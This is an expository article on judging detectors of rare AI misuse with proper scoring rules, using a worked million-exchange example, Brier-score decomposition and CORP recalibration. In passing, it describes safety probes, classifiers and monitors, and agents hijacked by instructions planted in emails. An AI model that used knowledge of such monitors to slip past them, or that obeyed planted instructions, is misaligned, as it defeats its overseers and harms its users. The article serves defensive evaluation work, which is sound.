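# Evaluating Detectors of Rare AI Misuse with Proper Scoring Rules

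## What does a misuse detector report, and why does rarity make it hard to judge?

A misuse detector automatically reads exchanges between an AI model and its users, or the actions of an AI agent, and scores how likely each case is to be harmful. AI developers use these detectors to catch requests for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, attempts to use a model for computer crime, and agents pursuing goals their users never set. Detectors are hard to evaluate because nearly everything they read in deployment is harmless. A useless detector can therefore do very well on common measures, such as the percentage of cases it classifies correctly. People who assess weather forecasts or medical tests face a similar problem, and one of their tools is the proper scoring rule, a penalty on stated probabilities that is lowest on average when the forecaster states the true probability.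 Applying such a rule to a misuse detector first requires understanding what the detector outputs and how people use it.

### The kinds of detector and what they output

A fine-tuned classifier is a language model trained further, on labelled examples, to separate harmful text from harmless text. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-known example. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to read each reply together with the request that prompted it. Publicly released "guard models" such as Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard are also fine-tuned classifiers. They read a written policy along with the text and answer "safe" or "unsafe" (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, 2026).

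A probe is far smaller. It is a simple classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes while processing text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They point out that the model has to compute its activations anyway, so the only added computation is running the probe.

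A prompted monitor is a general-purpose language model that receives the transcript and an instruction to judge it. It needs no special training, but running a second model could double the cost if that model is about as capable as the one it monitors.

Some misuse detectors report a number that resembles a probability, some report a grade, and some report a yes-or-no verdict. Probes and fine-tuned classifiers usually produce a number between 0 and 1. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured the probability that a prompted model assigned to the input being harmful. Pramod and colleagues asked their prompted monitors for a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and averaged several answers. The prompted monitor that Kramár and colleagues used returns only yes or no.

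To act on a score, a developer picks a threshold, and the detector flags any case that scores at or above it. The system may then block the case by refusing the request or cutting off the reply midway, escalate it to a slower and more accurate detector, or send it to a person for review. Large deployments combine these steps. In Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' system, a linear probe reads all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the combined system refuses 0.05%. Frequent false alarms from the probe are acceptable because, as Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains, users see no refusal when the probe escalates their traffic. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The probe alone decides cases above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a language model decides those in between.

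### A million exchanges

In an invented example, a model handles 1,000,000 exchanges, each consisting of one user message and the model's reply. Of these, 100 are harmful. Detector A flags 500 exchanges, of which 80 are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 420 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 999,480 | 999,500 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The four inner cells are the four outcomes: 80 true alerts, 420 false alarms, 20 misses and 999,480 correct dismissals. Every common error rate is one of these cells divided by a total, and most confusion about detectors comes from losing track of which total was used.

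The base rate is the share of cases that are harmful (here 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%). The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags (420 of 999,900, or 0.042%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful (80 of 500, or 16%).

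All of these figures describe the same detector on the same day. Reported alone, either the 80% or the 0.042% would make it sound excellent, but a reviewer who opens the flagged cases finds that five out of six are innocent.

The example's 500 flags per million exchanges is realistic because it matches the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. The 100 harmful exchanges are an assumption, as little has been published about the true number. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, for instance, assume that harmful inputs are a negligible share of real traffic and calculate their running costs on harmless inputs alone.

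Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector gets right, is a poor way to judge a detector when misuse is rare. Detector A makes 440 mistakes, 420 false alarms and 20 misses, so its accuracy is 99.956%. A detector that never flags anything is useless, but it makes only 100 mistakes and has an accuracy of 99.99%. It scores higher because accuracy here depends almost entirely on correct dismissals, which are easy when nearly every exchange is harmless. For the same reason, the absence of an alarm adds little reassurance. An exchange that detector A doesn't flag has a 99.998% chance of being harmless, compared with 99.99% for an exchange picked at random.

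### From error rates to precision

Precision follows from the other rates by Bayes' rule. Write π for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate. Then

precision = π × d / (π × d + (1 − π) × f)

The numerator is the share of all traffic that is both harmful and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that is harmless and flagged. For detector A, the numerator is 0.0001 × 0.8 = 0.00008, the added term is 0.9999 × 0.00042 = 0.00042, and the ratio is 0.00008 / 0.0005 = 0.16.

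The same rule is easier to follow in odds. Before any flag, the odds that an exchange is harmful are 1 to 9,999. A flag from detector A multiplies those odds by d/f, which is about 1,900. That is very strong evidence by ordinary standards, but the odds started so low that after the flag they are still only 80 to 420.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of leaving π out of this calculation. Someone who hears that detector A catches 80% of harmful exchanges and almost never flags a harmless one tends to assume that a flagged exchange is probably harmful. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) brought the point to computer security with a medical example. In the example, a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, so a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

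Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. He also found that the detection rate matters much less. If the detection rate falls from 100% to 70% at the stricter false alarm rate, the share of real alarms falls from two thirds to about 58%.

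Detector A behaves in the same way. If its developers improved it until it missed nothing, but the 420 false alarms stayed, precision would rise from 16% to 19%. If they instead removed 340 of the false alarms and left the 20 misses, precision would rise to 50%. When harmful cases are rare, precision depends mostly on how often the detector flags harmless ones.

Whether 16% is tolerable depends on what is done with each flag. A reviewer who works through detector A's flags reads about six exchanges for each harmful one, compared with 10,000 if the exchanges were picked at random, and many security teams would accept that. A rule that closed the account behind every flag would close accounts over 420 innocent exchanges to stop 80 harmful ones. Reviewers may also stop trusting the flags. Axelsson cites research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships which suggests that people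 stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts are false, and 84% of detector A's alerts are false. He admits that nobody had run such experiments on computer security staff, so how far the finding applies to them is a guess.

More than twenty years later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, still found no clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate amounts to. Pramod and colleagues, who are aware that misuse is rarer in the world than in their test set, compare AI monitors by the detection rate each reaches while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless runs. That is a reasonable way to rank research prototypes, but at that limit a detector applied to the million exchanges above would raise about 100,000 false alarms. Even if it caught all 100 harmful exchanges, only about one flag in a thousand would be right.

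Small test sets add to the difficulty because they cannot show whether a false alarm rate is low enough. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, estimates that if 1% of traffic were harmful, between 18% and 36% of the service's flags would be correct in three categories of harm, including bullying and social engineering. In three other categories, the service flagged no harmless English text. But each of those categories had fewer than 120 harmless texts, so the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.2%, which would make four out of five flags wrong. Detector A raises about one false alarm per 2,400 harmless exchanges. A test with 120 harmless exchanges would record no false alarms about 95% of the time, and a detector with ten times the false alarm rate would still record none in about 60% of such tests.

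### What AUROC leaves out

All the rates above depend on the threshold. For a measure that doesn't, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

The AUROC always compares one harmful case with one harmless case, so it doesn't reflect the base rate. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured the effect of this omission in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They studied agents that an attacker had hijacked by planting instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, and tested detectors on the record of each agent's actions. One simple detector reached an AUROC of 0.879. At its chosen threshold, it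 flagged 77% of attacked runs and 19% of harmless ones. If 2% of runs are attacked, its precision is 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% are attacked, precision falls to 0.4%. At the base rate of the million exchanges, 0.01%, the same error rates would make about one alert in 2,500 true.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still rank exchanges badly at the top of the list, which is the part reviewers read. Suppose a detector gives its highest scores to 1,000 harmless exchanges, its next highest to all 100 harmful ones, and lower scores to everything else. Each harmful exchange outranks 99.9% of the harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.999, but a team with time to read only the top 500 finds no harmful exchanges. If detector A gives one high score to the 500 exchanges it flags and one low score to the rest, its AUROC is only 0.90, yet the same team finds 80 harmful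 exchanges.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues considered the ordinary AUROC unreliable at the low false alarm rates a deployed system needs, so they used a version that gives more weight to low rates, from 10% down to 0.1%. This is an improvement, but detector A operates at a false alarm rate of 0.042%, below that range.

### Ranking cases and stating probabilities

So far, this section has used scores only to rank cases. Discrimination is a detector's ability to give harmful cases different scores from harmless ones. Calibration is a separate property. It measures how closely the probabilities a detector assigns match the observed frequencies of harmful cases. If a detector is well calibrated, about 16 in every 100 cases it scores at 0.16 turn out to be harmful.

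Suppose detector A gives a score of 0.16 to each of its 500 flagged exchanges and 0.00002 to all the others. Both scores match the table, since 80 of the 500 are harmful and so are 20 of the remaining 999,500. An overconfident copy of detector A flags the same 500 exchanges but gives each of them 0.9, and keeps the other scores the same. The two detectors flag and rank the exchanges identically, so they have the same detection rate, false alarm rate, precision and AUROC. But the copy's scores imply that 450 of the flagged exchanges are harmful, when only 80 are.

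If a team can read only 500 exchanges, the difference between the detectors doesn't matter, because both fill the queue with the same cases. Only the ranking matters for a fixed review queue. Calibration matters when a rule uses the probability itself. Suppose the developer suspends any account whose exchange is more likely than not to be harmful. With detector A, the developer suspends nobody, but with the overconfident copy, the developer acts on all 500 flags. Of these, 420 are harmless, though the developer believes that only 50 are. Calibration also matters when someone adds up scores to estimate total misuse or compares the scores of two different detectors.

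Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use "calibrate" to mean moving a classifier's threshold until it refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot transcripts. This sets how often the classifier refuses, but doesn't establish whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm. There is reason to doubt that it does. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their classifiers on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and probabilities learned from that mix need not hold where only one prompt in 10,000 is harmful.

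Calibration alone is of little use. A detector that gives every exchange a score of 0.0001, the base rate, is perfectly calibrated but cannot separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. A single grade for a detector therefore has to reflect both calibration and the ability to separate exchanges, as the Brier score does. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor separation. Once reviewers have read the overconfident copy's 500 flags and found 80 harmful exchanges, the developer can correct its calibration by replacing 0.9 with 0.16. But if a detector has given a harmful exchange the same score as a million harmless ones, relabelling its scores cannot separate them.

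## How does the Brier score separate miscalibration from discrimination?

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability of harm a detector assigns to each exchange and the outcome, which is 1 if the exchange is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Suppose a detector assigns an exchange a probability of 0.16. The squared difference is (0.16 − 1)² = 0.7056 if the exchange is harmful and 0.16² = 0.0256 if it is harmless. Lower Brier scores are better, and a detector gets a perfect score of 0 only if it assigns 1 to every harmful exchange and 0 to every harmless one.

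When misuse is rare, the mean squared error is very small (0.0000872 for detector A), so the total over the million exchanges, 87.2, is easier to work with. This total splits exactly into a part for miscalibration, a part for discrimination and a part that depends only on the base rate. The split uses the same algebra that makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

### Proper and improper penalties

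A proper scoring rule is strictly proper if stating the true probability is the only way to get the lowest expected penalty. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Glenn Brier with first looking for a penalty that a dishonest forecaster could not game, in 1950, and John McCarthy with first stating the general condition clearly, in 1956.

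The proof for the Brier score takes one line. Suppose an exchange is harmful with probability q and the detector states x. The penalty is (1 − x)² with probability q, and x² with probability 1 − q, so the expected penalty is

q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q)

Both sides expand to q − 2qx + x². On the right, the detector's stated probability x appears only in (x − q)², which is zero when x equals q and positive otherwise, so only stating the true probability minimizes the expected penalty. The remaining term, q(1 − q), is the penalty that even an honest and well-informed forecaster should expect, because the outcome is uncertain.

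The log score is the mean negative logarithm of the probability the detector assigned to the actual outcome. If the detector gives an exchange probability x of being harmful, the penalty is −log x if it is harmful and −log(1 − x) if it is harmless. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is −q log x − (1 − q) log(1 − x). Its slope in x is −q/x + (1 − q)/(1 − x), which is zero only at x = q, so the log score is also strictly proper. It penalizes extreme mistakes much more than squared error does. A harmful exchange scored at exactly 0 adds 1 to the total squared error but makes the log score infinite.

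Absolute error, the plain distance between x and the outcome, looks like an equally sensible penalty, but it isn't proper. Its expected value is

q(1 − x) + (1 − q)x = q + (1 − 2q)x

This is a straight line in x. When q is below one half, the line rises with x, so stating 0 gives the lowest expected penalty, whatever the exact value of q. When q is above one half, the best statement is 1. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson use this "linear score" to illustrate hedging, their term for stating something other than one's true belief to get a better score.

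Almost every exchange a misuse detector scores has a probability of harm below one half, so a score of zero nearly always gives the lowest expected absolute error. Detector A's calibrated scores give a total absolute error of 174.4 over the million exchanges, with 134.4 from the flagged group and 40.0 from the rest. A detector that scored every exchange at 0 would appear much better, with a total of 100, one for each harmful exchange. Squared error ranks the two correctly, with totals of 87.2 for detector A and 100 for the detector that always scores 0.

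Accuracy has a subtler defect. Its complement, the misclassification rate, is the share of cases where the stated probability falls on the wrong side of one half. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) notes that this rate is proper but not strictly proper. The true probability minimises the expected penalty, but so does every other probability on the same side of one half. Detector A's 0.16 for a flagged exchange therefore scores the same as 0.49 or 0. As a result, the misclassification rate can't reveal most miscalibration, and separating the 500 exchanges from the rest doesn't improve detector A's score.

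### Murphy's split

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the standard decomposition of the Brier score in 1973, after related work that Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, trace back to 1963. It starts by sorting the cases into groups with equal scores. Say that group k contains n_k exchanges, that the detector gave each of them the score x_k, and that a share q_k of them turned out to be harmful. The identity from the proof holds for observed shares as well as for probabilities, so the squared errors in the group add up to

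n_k(x_k − q_k)² + n_k q_k(1 − q_k)

The expression n_k(x_k − q_k)² is the cost of miscalibration, since it disappears if the detector states the group's true share. The expression n_k q_k(1 − q_k) is what would remain after such a correction. To see how much discrimination has reduced that remainder, compare it with the total for a forecaster who cannot tell exchanges apart and gives every one of the n exchanges the base rate π. That total is nπ(1 − π). By the ordinary rule that the variance of a population equals the variance within its groups plus the variance between them,

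Σ n_k q_k(1 − q_k) = nπ(1 − π) − Σ n_k(q_k − π)²

where Σ means a sum over all groups. Putting the pieces together gives

total squared error = Σ n_k(x_k − q_k)² − Σ n_k(q_k − π)² + nπ(1 − π)

or, in short, MCB − DSC + UNC. Murphy's names for these were reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Newer papers speak of miscalibration (MCB), discrimination (DSC) and uncertainty (UNC), which avoids the oddity that a high "reliability" is bad.

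MCB grows with the squared gap between the probability x_k that the detector assigns to a group and the share of that group that reviewers find harmful. DSC grows as the groups' harmful shares move away from the base rate. The probabilities x_k don't appear in DSC, so changing them leaves it unchanged as long as different groups keep different probabilities. UNC is the same for every detector tested on the same traffic.

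Detector A gives its 500 flagged exchanges a score of 0.16 and the other 999,500 a score of about 0.00002. Each score equals the observed share of misuse in its group, so MCB is 0. DSC is 12.8, nearly all of it from the flagged group, which contributes 500 × (0.16 − 0.0001)². UNC is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999, or 100.0 after rounding. The total is 0 − 12.8 + 100.0 = 87.2. Adding up the squared errors directly gives the same total, with 67.2 from the 80 true alerts and 420 false alarms and almost exactly 1 from each of the 20 misses.

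A-prime, the overconfident copy of detector A, gives the same 500 exchanges a score of 0.9. Its MCB is 500 × (0.9 − 0.16)² = 273.8.

| | MCB | DSC | UNC | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.0 | 12.8 | 100.0 | 87.2 |
| A-prime | 273.8 | 12.8 | 100.0 | 361.0 |

These two detectors have the same detection rate, precision and AUROC but different Brier scores, and the decomposition attributes the whole difference to calibration. Most of A-prime's total comes from its 420 false alarms, each of which adds 0.9² = 0.81. Although A-prime finds 80 of the 100 harmful exchanges, its total is higher than the 100.0 that a constant forecast at the base rate would get.

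Judging forecasts by calibration alone can be as misleading as ignoring calibration. Dimitriadis and Puke compared two models that forecast, one day ahead, how much the price of a stock-index future would vary. The model that used trading data from within the day had a mean score of 1.775, and a simpler one had 2.522, where lower is better. Yet a standard calibration test rejected the better model and passed the worse one. Splitting the scores explains this result, because the better model had slightly more miscalibration (0.034 against 0.000) but much more discrimination (6.732 against 5.951). Dimitriadis and Puke worry that banking rules built on such tests push banks towards less informative forecasts. A developer who approved misuse detectors by a calibration test alone would likewise risk favouring less informative detectors.

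### The same split for other scores

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) derives the same split for every strictly proper score, using two quantities. The entropy of a probability q is the expected penalty for stating q when q is true. The divergence of x from q is the extra expected penalty for stating x instead, which is never negative because the score is proper. For the Brier score, the entropy is q(1 − q) and the divergence is (x − q)², the two terms in the identity above. For the log score, they are Shannon's entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

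The derivation follows the same steps as before. The mean penalty in a group of equal forecasts is the entropy of the group's true share plus the divergence of the stated probability from it. A forecaster who always states the base rate has a mean penalty equal to the entropy of the base rate. That penalty also equals the average entropy of the groups' shares plus the average divergence of the base rate from them. Subtracting one from the other gives

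mean score = average divergence of stated probabilities from true shares − average divergence of the base rate from true shares + entropy of the base rate

which is again MCB − DSC + UNC. DeGroot and Fienberg had proved this for two-outcome events in 1982, as Bröcker acknowledges. His version covers any finite number of outcomes, so it would also apply to a detector that divides its probability among several kinds of harm.

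The same miscalibration can still be small under one proper score and large under another. A follow-up study, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023), split the scores of four services that forecast solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had an MCB of only 0.007 under the Brier score. Their MCB was infinite under the log score because the agency had at least once given zero probability to an event that then happened. A misuse detector that rounds its lowest scores down to 0 risks an infinite MCB under the log score for the same reason.

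### Why the answer depends on the bins

Murphy's split is exact when many exchanges share each score, as they do for detector A. Most probes and fine-tuned classifiers output long decimals, so nearly every exchange gets a unique score. Grouping equal scores then puts one exchange in each group, so each group's harmful share is 0 or 1 and DSC equals UNC. Even a detector that issued random numbers would appear to discriminate perfectly, and its whole Brier score would count as miscalibration. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) call this kind of decomposition degenerate in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* and reject it for practical use.

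The usual remedy is to divide the scale from 0 to 1 into bins and treat all scores in a bin as one group. Forecasters use the same bins to draw a reliability diagram, which plots the observed frequency on the vertical axis against the stated probability on the horizontal axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. A-prime would have one point in the bottom left corner, representing 999,500 exchanges, and another at (0.9, 0.16), far below the diagonal.

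The number of bins is a matter of taste. Wide bins hide real differences between scores, and narrow bins contain too few cases to measure a frequency. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, redraw a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. With ten bins, there are 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, and it rained after 8 of them, or 53% of the time. With five bins, a pattern appears, with the higher forecasts about ten percentage points too low, and with two bins, most of the information is lost.

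Small changes in the number of bins can completely change a reliability diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan plotted rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got three very different diagrams from the same data. The expected calibration error, which averages the gap between stated probability and observed frequency over bins, is also sensitive to the number of bins. A 2022 review quoted in the solar flare study warns that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", on purpose or by accident.

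Binning distorts the decomposition more when events are rare, because nearly all the scores are close to zero. If an analyst sorts detector A's scores into ten equal bins, 0.16 and 0.00002 fall into different bins, and MCB and DSC are unchanged. With five equal bins, both scores fall into the bin from 0 to 0.2. The mean score and the harmful share in that bin are both 0.0001, so MCB and DSC are both 0, which hides all of detector A's discrimination. The components also no longer add up to the true total of 87.2, since 0 − 0 + 100.0 is 100.0.

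### The CORP method

In 2020, Dimitriadis and colleagues proposed a method that determines the bins from the data. They named it CORP, for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. It assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of harm. Under that constraint, it finds the recalibrated probabilities that best fit the outcomes, a procedure called isotonic regression.

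The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm solves this task by merging neighbouring blocks of exchanges. It sorts the exchanges by score, from lowest to highest, and groups those with equal scores into one block. Each block gets its observed harmful share. If a block has a higher share than the next one, this violates the assumption that the share never falls as the score rises, so the algorithm merges the two and gives the merged block their combined share. If that share is lower than the share of the block before it, the algorithm merges those two as well. It stops when no block has a higher share than the next. The remaining blocks are the bins, and their shares are the recalibrated probabilities.

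Here is the algorithm at work on six exchanges, three of them harmful.

| Original score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recalibrated | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The exchange scored at 0.3 is harmful and the next one is not, so the algorithm merges them into a block with a harmful share of 1/2. The exchange at 0.6 is harmless, and its share of 0 is below 1/2, so the algorithm adds it to the block, which lowers the block's share to 1/3. The shares now rise from 0 to 1/3 to 1, so the algorithm stops.

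CORP then obtains the parts of the score by subtraction. It needs the score of the original forecasts, the score of the recalibrated forecasts, and the score of a constant forecast at the observed base rate:

MCB = original score − recalibrated score

DSC = constant forecast's score − recalibrated score

UNC = constant forecast's score

In the small example, the total squared error is 1.07 for the original scores, 0.67 for the recalibrated scores and 1.50 for a constant forecast of one half. MCB is the error removed by recalibrating, 1.07 − 0.67 = 0.40. DSC is how much the recalibrated scores improve on the constant forecast, 1.50 − 0.67 = 0.83. UNC is the constant forecast's error, 1.50. Arnold and colleagues credit this reading of Murphy's split to Siegert, who set it out in 2017. It works for any proper score because it only requires computing the score for the original, recalibrated and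 constant forecasts.

For A-prime, the algorithm merges no blocks because the harmful share already rises with the score, from about 0.00002 in the low block to 0.16 in the high block. The recalibrated scores are the same as detector A's, with a total of 87.2, so MCB is 361.0 − 87.2 = 273.8 and DSC is 100.0 − 87.2 = 12.8, as before. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree under the Brier score when the harmful share never falls as the score rises.

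They also prove that the three parts add up exactly and that neither MCB nor DSC can be negative, which earlier methods didn't ensure. MCB is zero if the original forecasts match the observed frequencies, and DSC is zero if the recalibrated forecasts are all the same. Of all the relabellings that keep the forecasts in the same order, the algorithm finds the one that is best under every proper score. It has no settings to adjust, so two analysts with the same data get the same result.

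A CORP reliability diagram plots the recalibrated probability against the original score. To show how far the curve could deviate from the diagonal by chance, the analyst can assume the stated probabilities are right, simulate many sets of outcomes from them, and rerun the algorithm on each set. A consistency band contains 90% of the simulated curves, and an observed curve that leaves the band suggests real miscalibration. The method treats cases as independent, which may not hold for misuse, since one determined user can send dozens of related requests.

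The assumption about order also has a drawback, because it can make miscalibration look like poor discrimination. Suppose a faulty version of detector A had its labels swapped, so that the 500 suspicious exchanges got 0.00002 and all the others got 0.16. Murphy's formula would still give it a DSC of 12.8, because the two groups have different harmful shares, and would attribute the fault to miscalibration. CORP would merge everything into one block and report a DSC of zero. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes the general case, in which the isotonic discrimination term absorbs part of any miscalibration that runs against the order of the scores. CORP's result seems more useful for a detector whose users set a threshold and act on everything above it, since the swapped scores would be unusable as they stand.

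### What a handful of harmful cases does to the estimates

The algorithm fits the recalibrated probabilities to the same outcomes used to score them, so the recalibrated score is lower than it would be on fresh data. MCB and DSC are both calculated by subtracting that score from another, so both are too high. The detector therefore seems worse calibrated and better at telling cases apart than it is.

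With plenty of data, the effect can be small. In an insurance premium example from *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), the true miscalibration is 1.2274, and subtracting scores gives an estimate of 1.2591. Directly measuring the divergence between stated and recalibrated values gives 0.9934, which is too low.

The effect can be large when there are few harmful cases, even if the sample contains many harmless ones. Suppose detector A gave its 500 flagged exchanges slightly different scores, all close to 0.16 and in random order. The detector would still be calibrated for practical purposes, with a true MCB of essentially 0 and a true DSC of 12.8. But some runs of harmful exchanges would fall near the top of the order by chance, and the algorithm would count them as discrimination. On average this would add 0.16 × 0.84 × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/500), or about 0.8, to both MCB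 and DSC.

An error of 0.8 on 12.8 is tolerable. With only a tenth of the traffic, there would be 10 harmful exchanges, 8 of them among 50 flags. The true DSC would fall to 1.28 because it sums over fewer exchanges, but the spurious part would fall only to about 0.5. The estimated DSC would then be more than a third too high on average, and a calibrated detector would show an MCB of about 0.5.

A sample of 10,000 exchanges is likely to contain only one harmful exchange. If that exchange happens to have the highest score, the algorithm assigns it a probability of 1 and all the others 0, so the detector appears to discriminate perfectly based on a single case.

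Dimitriadis and Puke cite this tendency to overfit as a reason to recalibrate with a linear regression of outcomes on scores instead, which requires estimating only a slope and an intercept. Under mild conditions, the components of their decomposition cannot be negative. They also derive formal tests for whether two forecasters differ in MCB or in DSC. However, a straight line may fit a misuse detector's outcomes poorly if the probability of harm stays near zero over most of the score range and rises steeply near the top.

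Another option is to fit the recalibration on one part of the data and score it on the rest, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) advise in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*. This removes the optimistic bias that comes from scoring the recalibration on the data used to fit it, but MCB and DSC can then be negative, and each step has even fewer harmful cases.

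### What recalibration can and cannot repair

MCB is the part of the score that a developer can remove without building a new detector. For A-prime, a recalibration map that turns 0.9 into 0.16 removes all 273.8 points of miscalibration and brings the total down to 87.2. No relabelling can go lower, because forecasts that state the true share for each original score get the best expected score of any forecasts computed from the originals, as Bröcker proved.

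Developers usually want the map to be monotone, meaning that it never reverses the order of two scores. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that any set of cases a developer could flag with a threshold on the new scores could also be flagged with a threshold on the old ones. Apart from ties, the achievable detection and false alarm rates stay the same, and so does the AUROC. A monotone map can lose information by merging scores, but it can't add any. In the extreme case, replacing every score with 0.0001 also reduces MCB to zero, but it reduces DSC to zero as well.

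Weather forecasts for Niamey show how much fixable miscalibration can worsen a detector's Brier score. Forecasts from a leading European weather model scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast. Their miscalibration (MCB) was 0.066 and their discrimination (DSC) was 0.044, so they contained useful information, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Statistical correction reduced the MCB to 0.018 and improved the Brier score to 0.232, although the DSC fell to 0.030. A separate statistical model had the best score, 0.206, mainly because its DSC was higher, at 0.056.

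The choice between two detectors can therefore depend on whether the developer is willing to recalibrate. Among the solar flare services, the Korean agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. Dublin's forecasts had more discrimination (0.052 against 0.035), but their greater miscalibration outweighed this advantage. If both services had recalibrated perfectly, Dublin would have had the better score, about 0.159 against 0.176. These figures come from fitting and scoring the recalibration on the same data, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

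In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a language model's activations whether a passage contains the answer to a question. For negative examples, they trained one set of probes on the original passages that lacked the answer and the other set on questions with no passage at all. They then calibrated both sets on the same labelled examples, but a difference between the sets remained.

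For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two language models, the probes trained on real passages still had a lower Brier score on new articles, 0.088 against 0.106. In the CORP decomposition, most of the gap came from discrimination (DSC), 0.167 against 0.152, while miscalibration (MCB) differed by only 0.002. Developers use the same technique for misuse probes, although this task wasn't misuse detection and the test set was evenly balanced. The weaker probes needed different training examples, and recalibrating their scores could not make up for that.

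Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that the average of several calibrated scores may not be calibrated. A developer who merges a probe and a classifier into one score should therefore check the calibration of the combined score, even if each component passed its own check.

A detector reduces a whole exchange, perhaps thousands of words, to one number. In their main result, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split the expected Brier score into miscalibration, the information lost in that reduction, and the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal reader of the full input. In their example, there are two equally common kinds of input. The event happens for 90% of one kind and 10% of the other, and a forecaster gives every input a score of 0.5. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated because half of all inputs lead to the event. Its expected Brier score is 0.25, of which 0.16 is lost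 information and 0.09 is remaining uncertainty. A reliability diagram could not reveal the lost information because it contains only scores and outcomes.

The same ambiguity applies to detector A, whose flagged group accounts for 67.2 of its total of 87.2. Each of the 500 exchanges in that group may be a borderline case with a 16% chance of being harmful, in which case no detector could do better. It may also be that the text of each exchange shows whether it is harmful, and detector A discards that information by giving them all the same probability. Its MCB is 0 in both cases. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest estimating the loss with a stronger reference model that reads the full input. For misuse, there is some reason to expect that much of the loss is avoidable, since the labels often come from reviewers who read the same text. Avoiding it requires a detector that reads the exchange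 again, as the larger classifier does in the two-stage system of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues.

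## Why can a useful detector score worse than one that never raises an alarm?

A-prime, the overconfident copy of detector A, finds 80 of the 100 harmful exchanges, yet its total squared error is 361.0. A detector that scores every exchange at 0, and so never raises an alarm, has a total of only 100.

The excess comes from the 420 harmless exchanges that A-prime scored at 0.9, which add 340.2. Its 80 true alerts and 20 misses add only 20.8, about a fifth of the silent detector's total. Compared with staying silent, flagging a harmful exchange at 0.9 lowers the total by 0.99, and flagging a harmless one raises it by 0.81. Only 16% of A-prime's flags are right, and at least 45% would have to be for it to do no worse than the silent detector.

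If a share q of any group of exchanges is harmful, giving each one a probability of x raises the average penalty by (x − q)² compared with giving each one q, and giving each one 0 raises it by q². Zero therefore scores better whenever x is more than twice q, as Serafini, Naylor and colleagues note in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021). For detector A's 500 flagged exchanges, the limit is 0.32. Giving them 0.30 would score better than giving them 0, but giving them 0.35 would score worse, even though a detector would flag the same exchanges either way.

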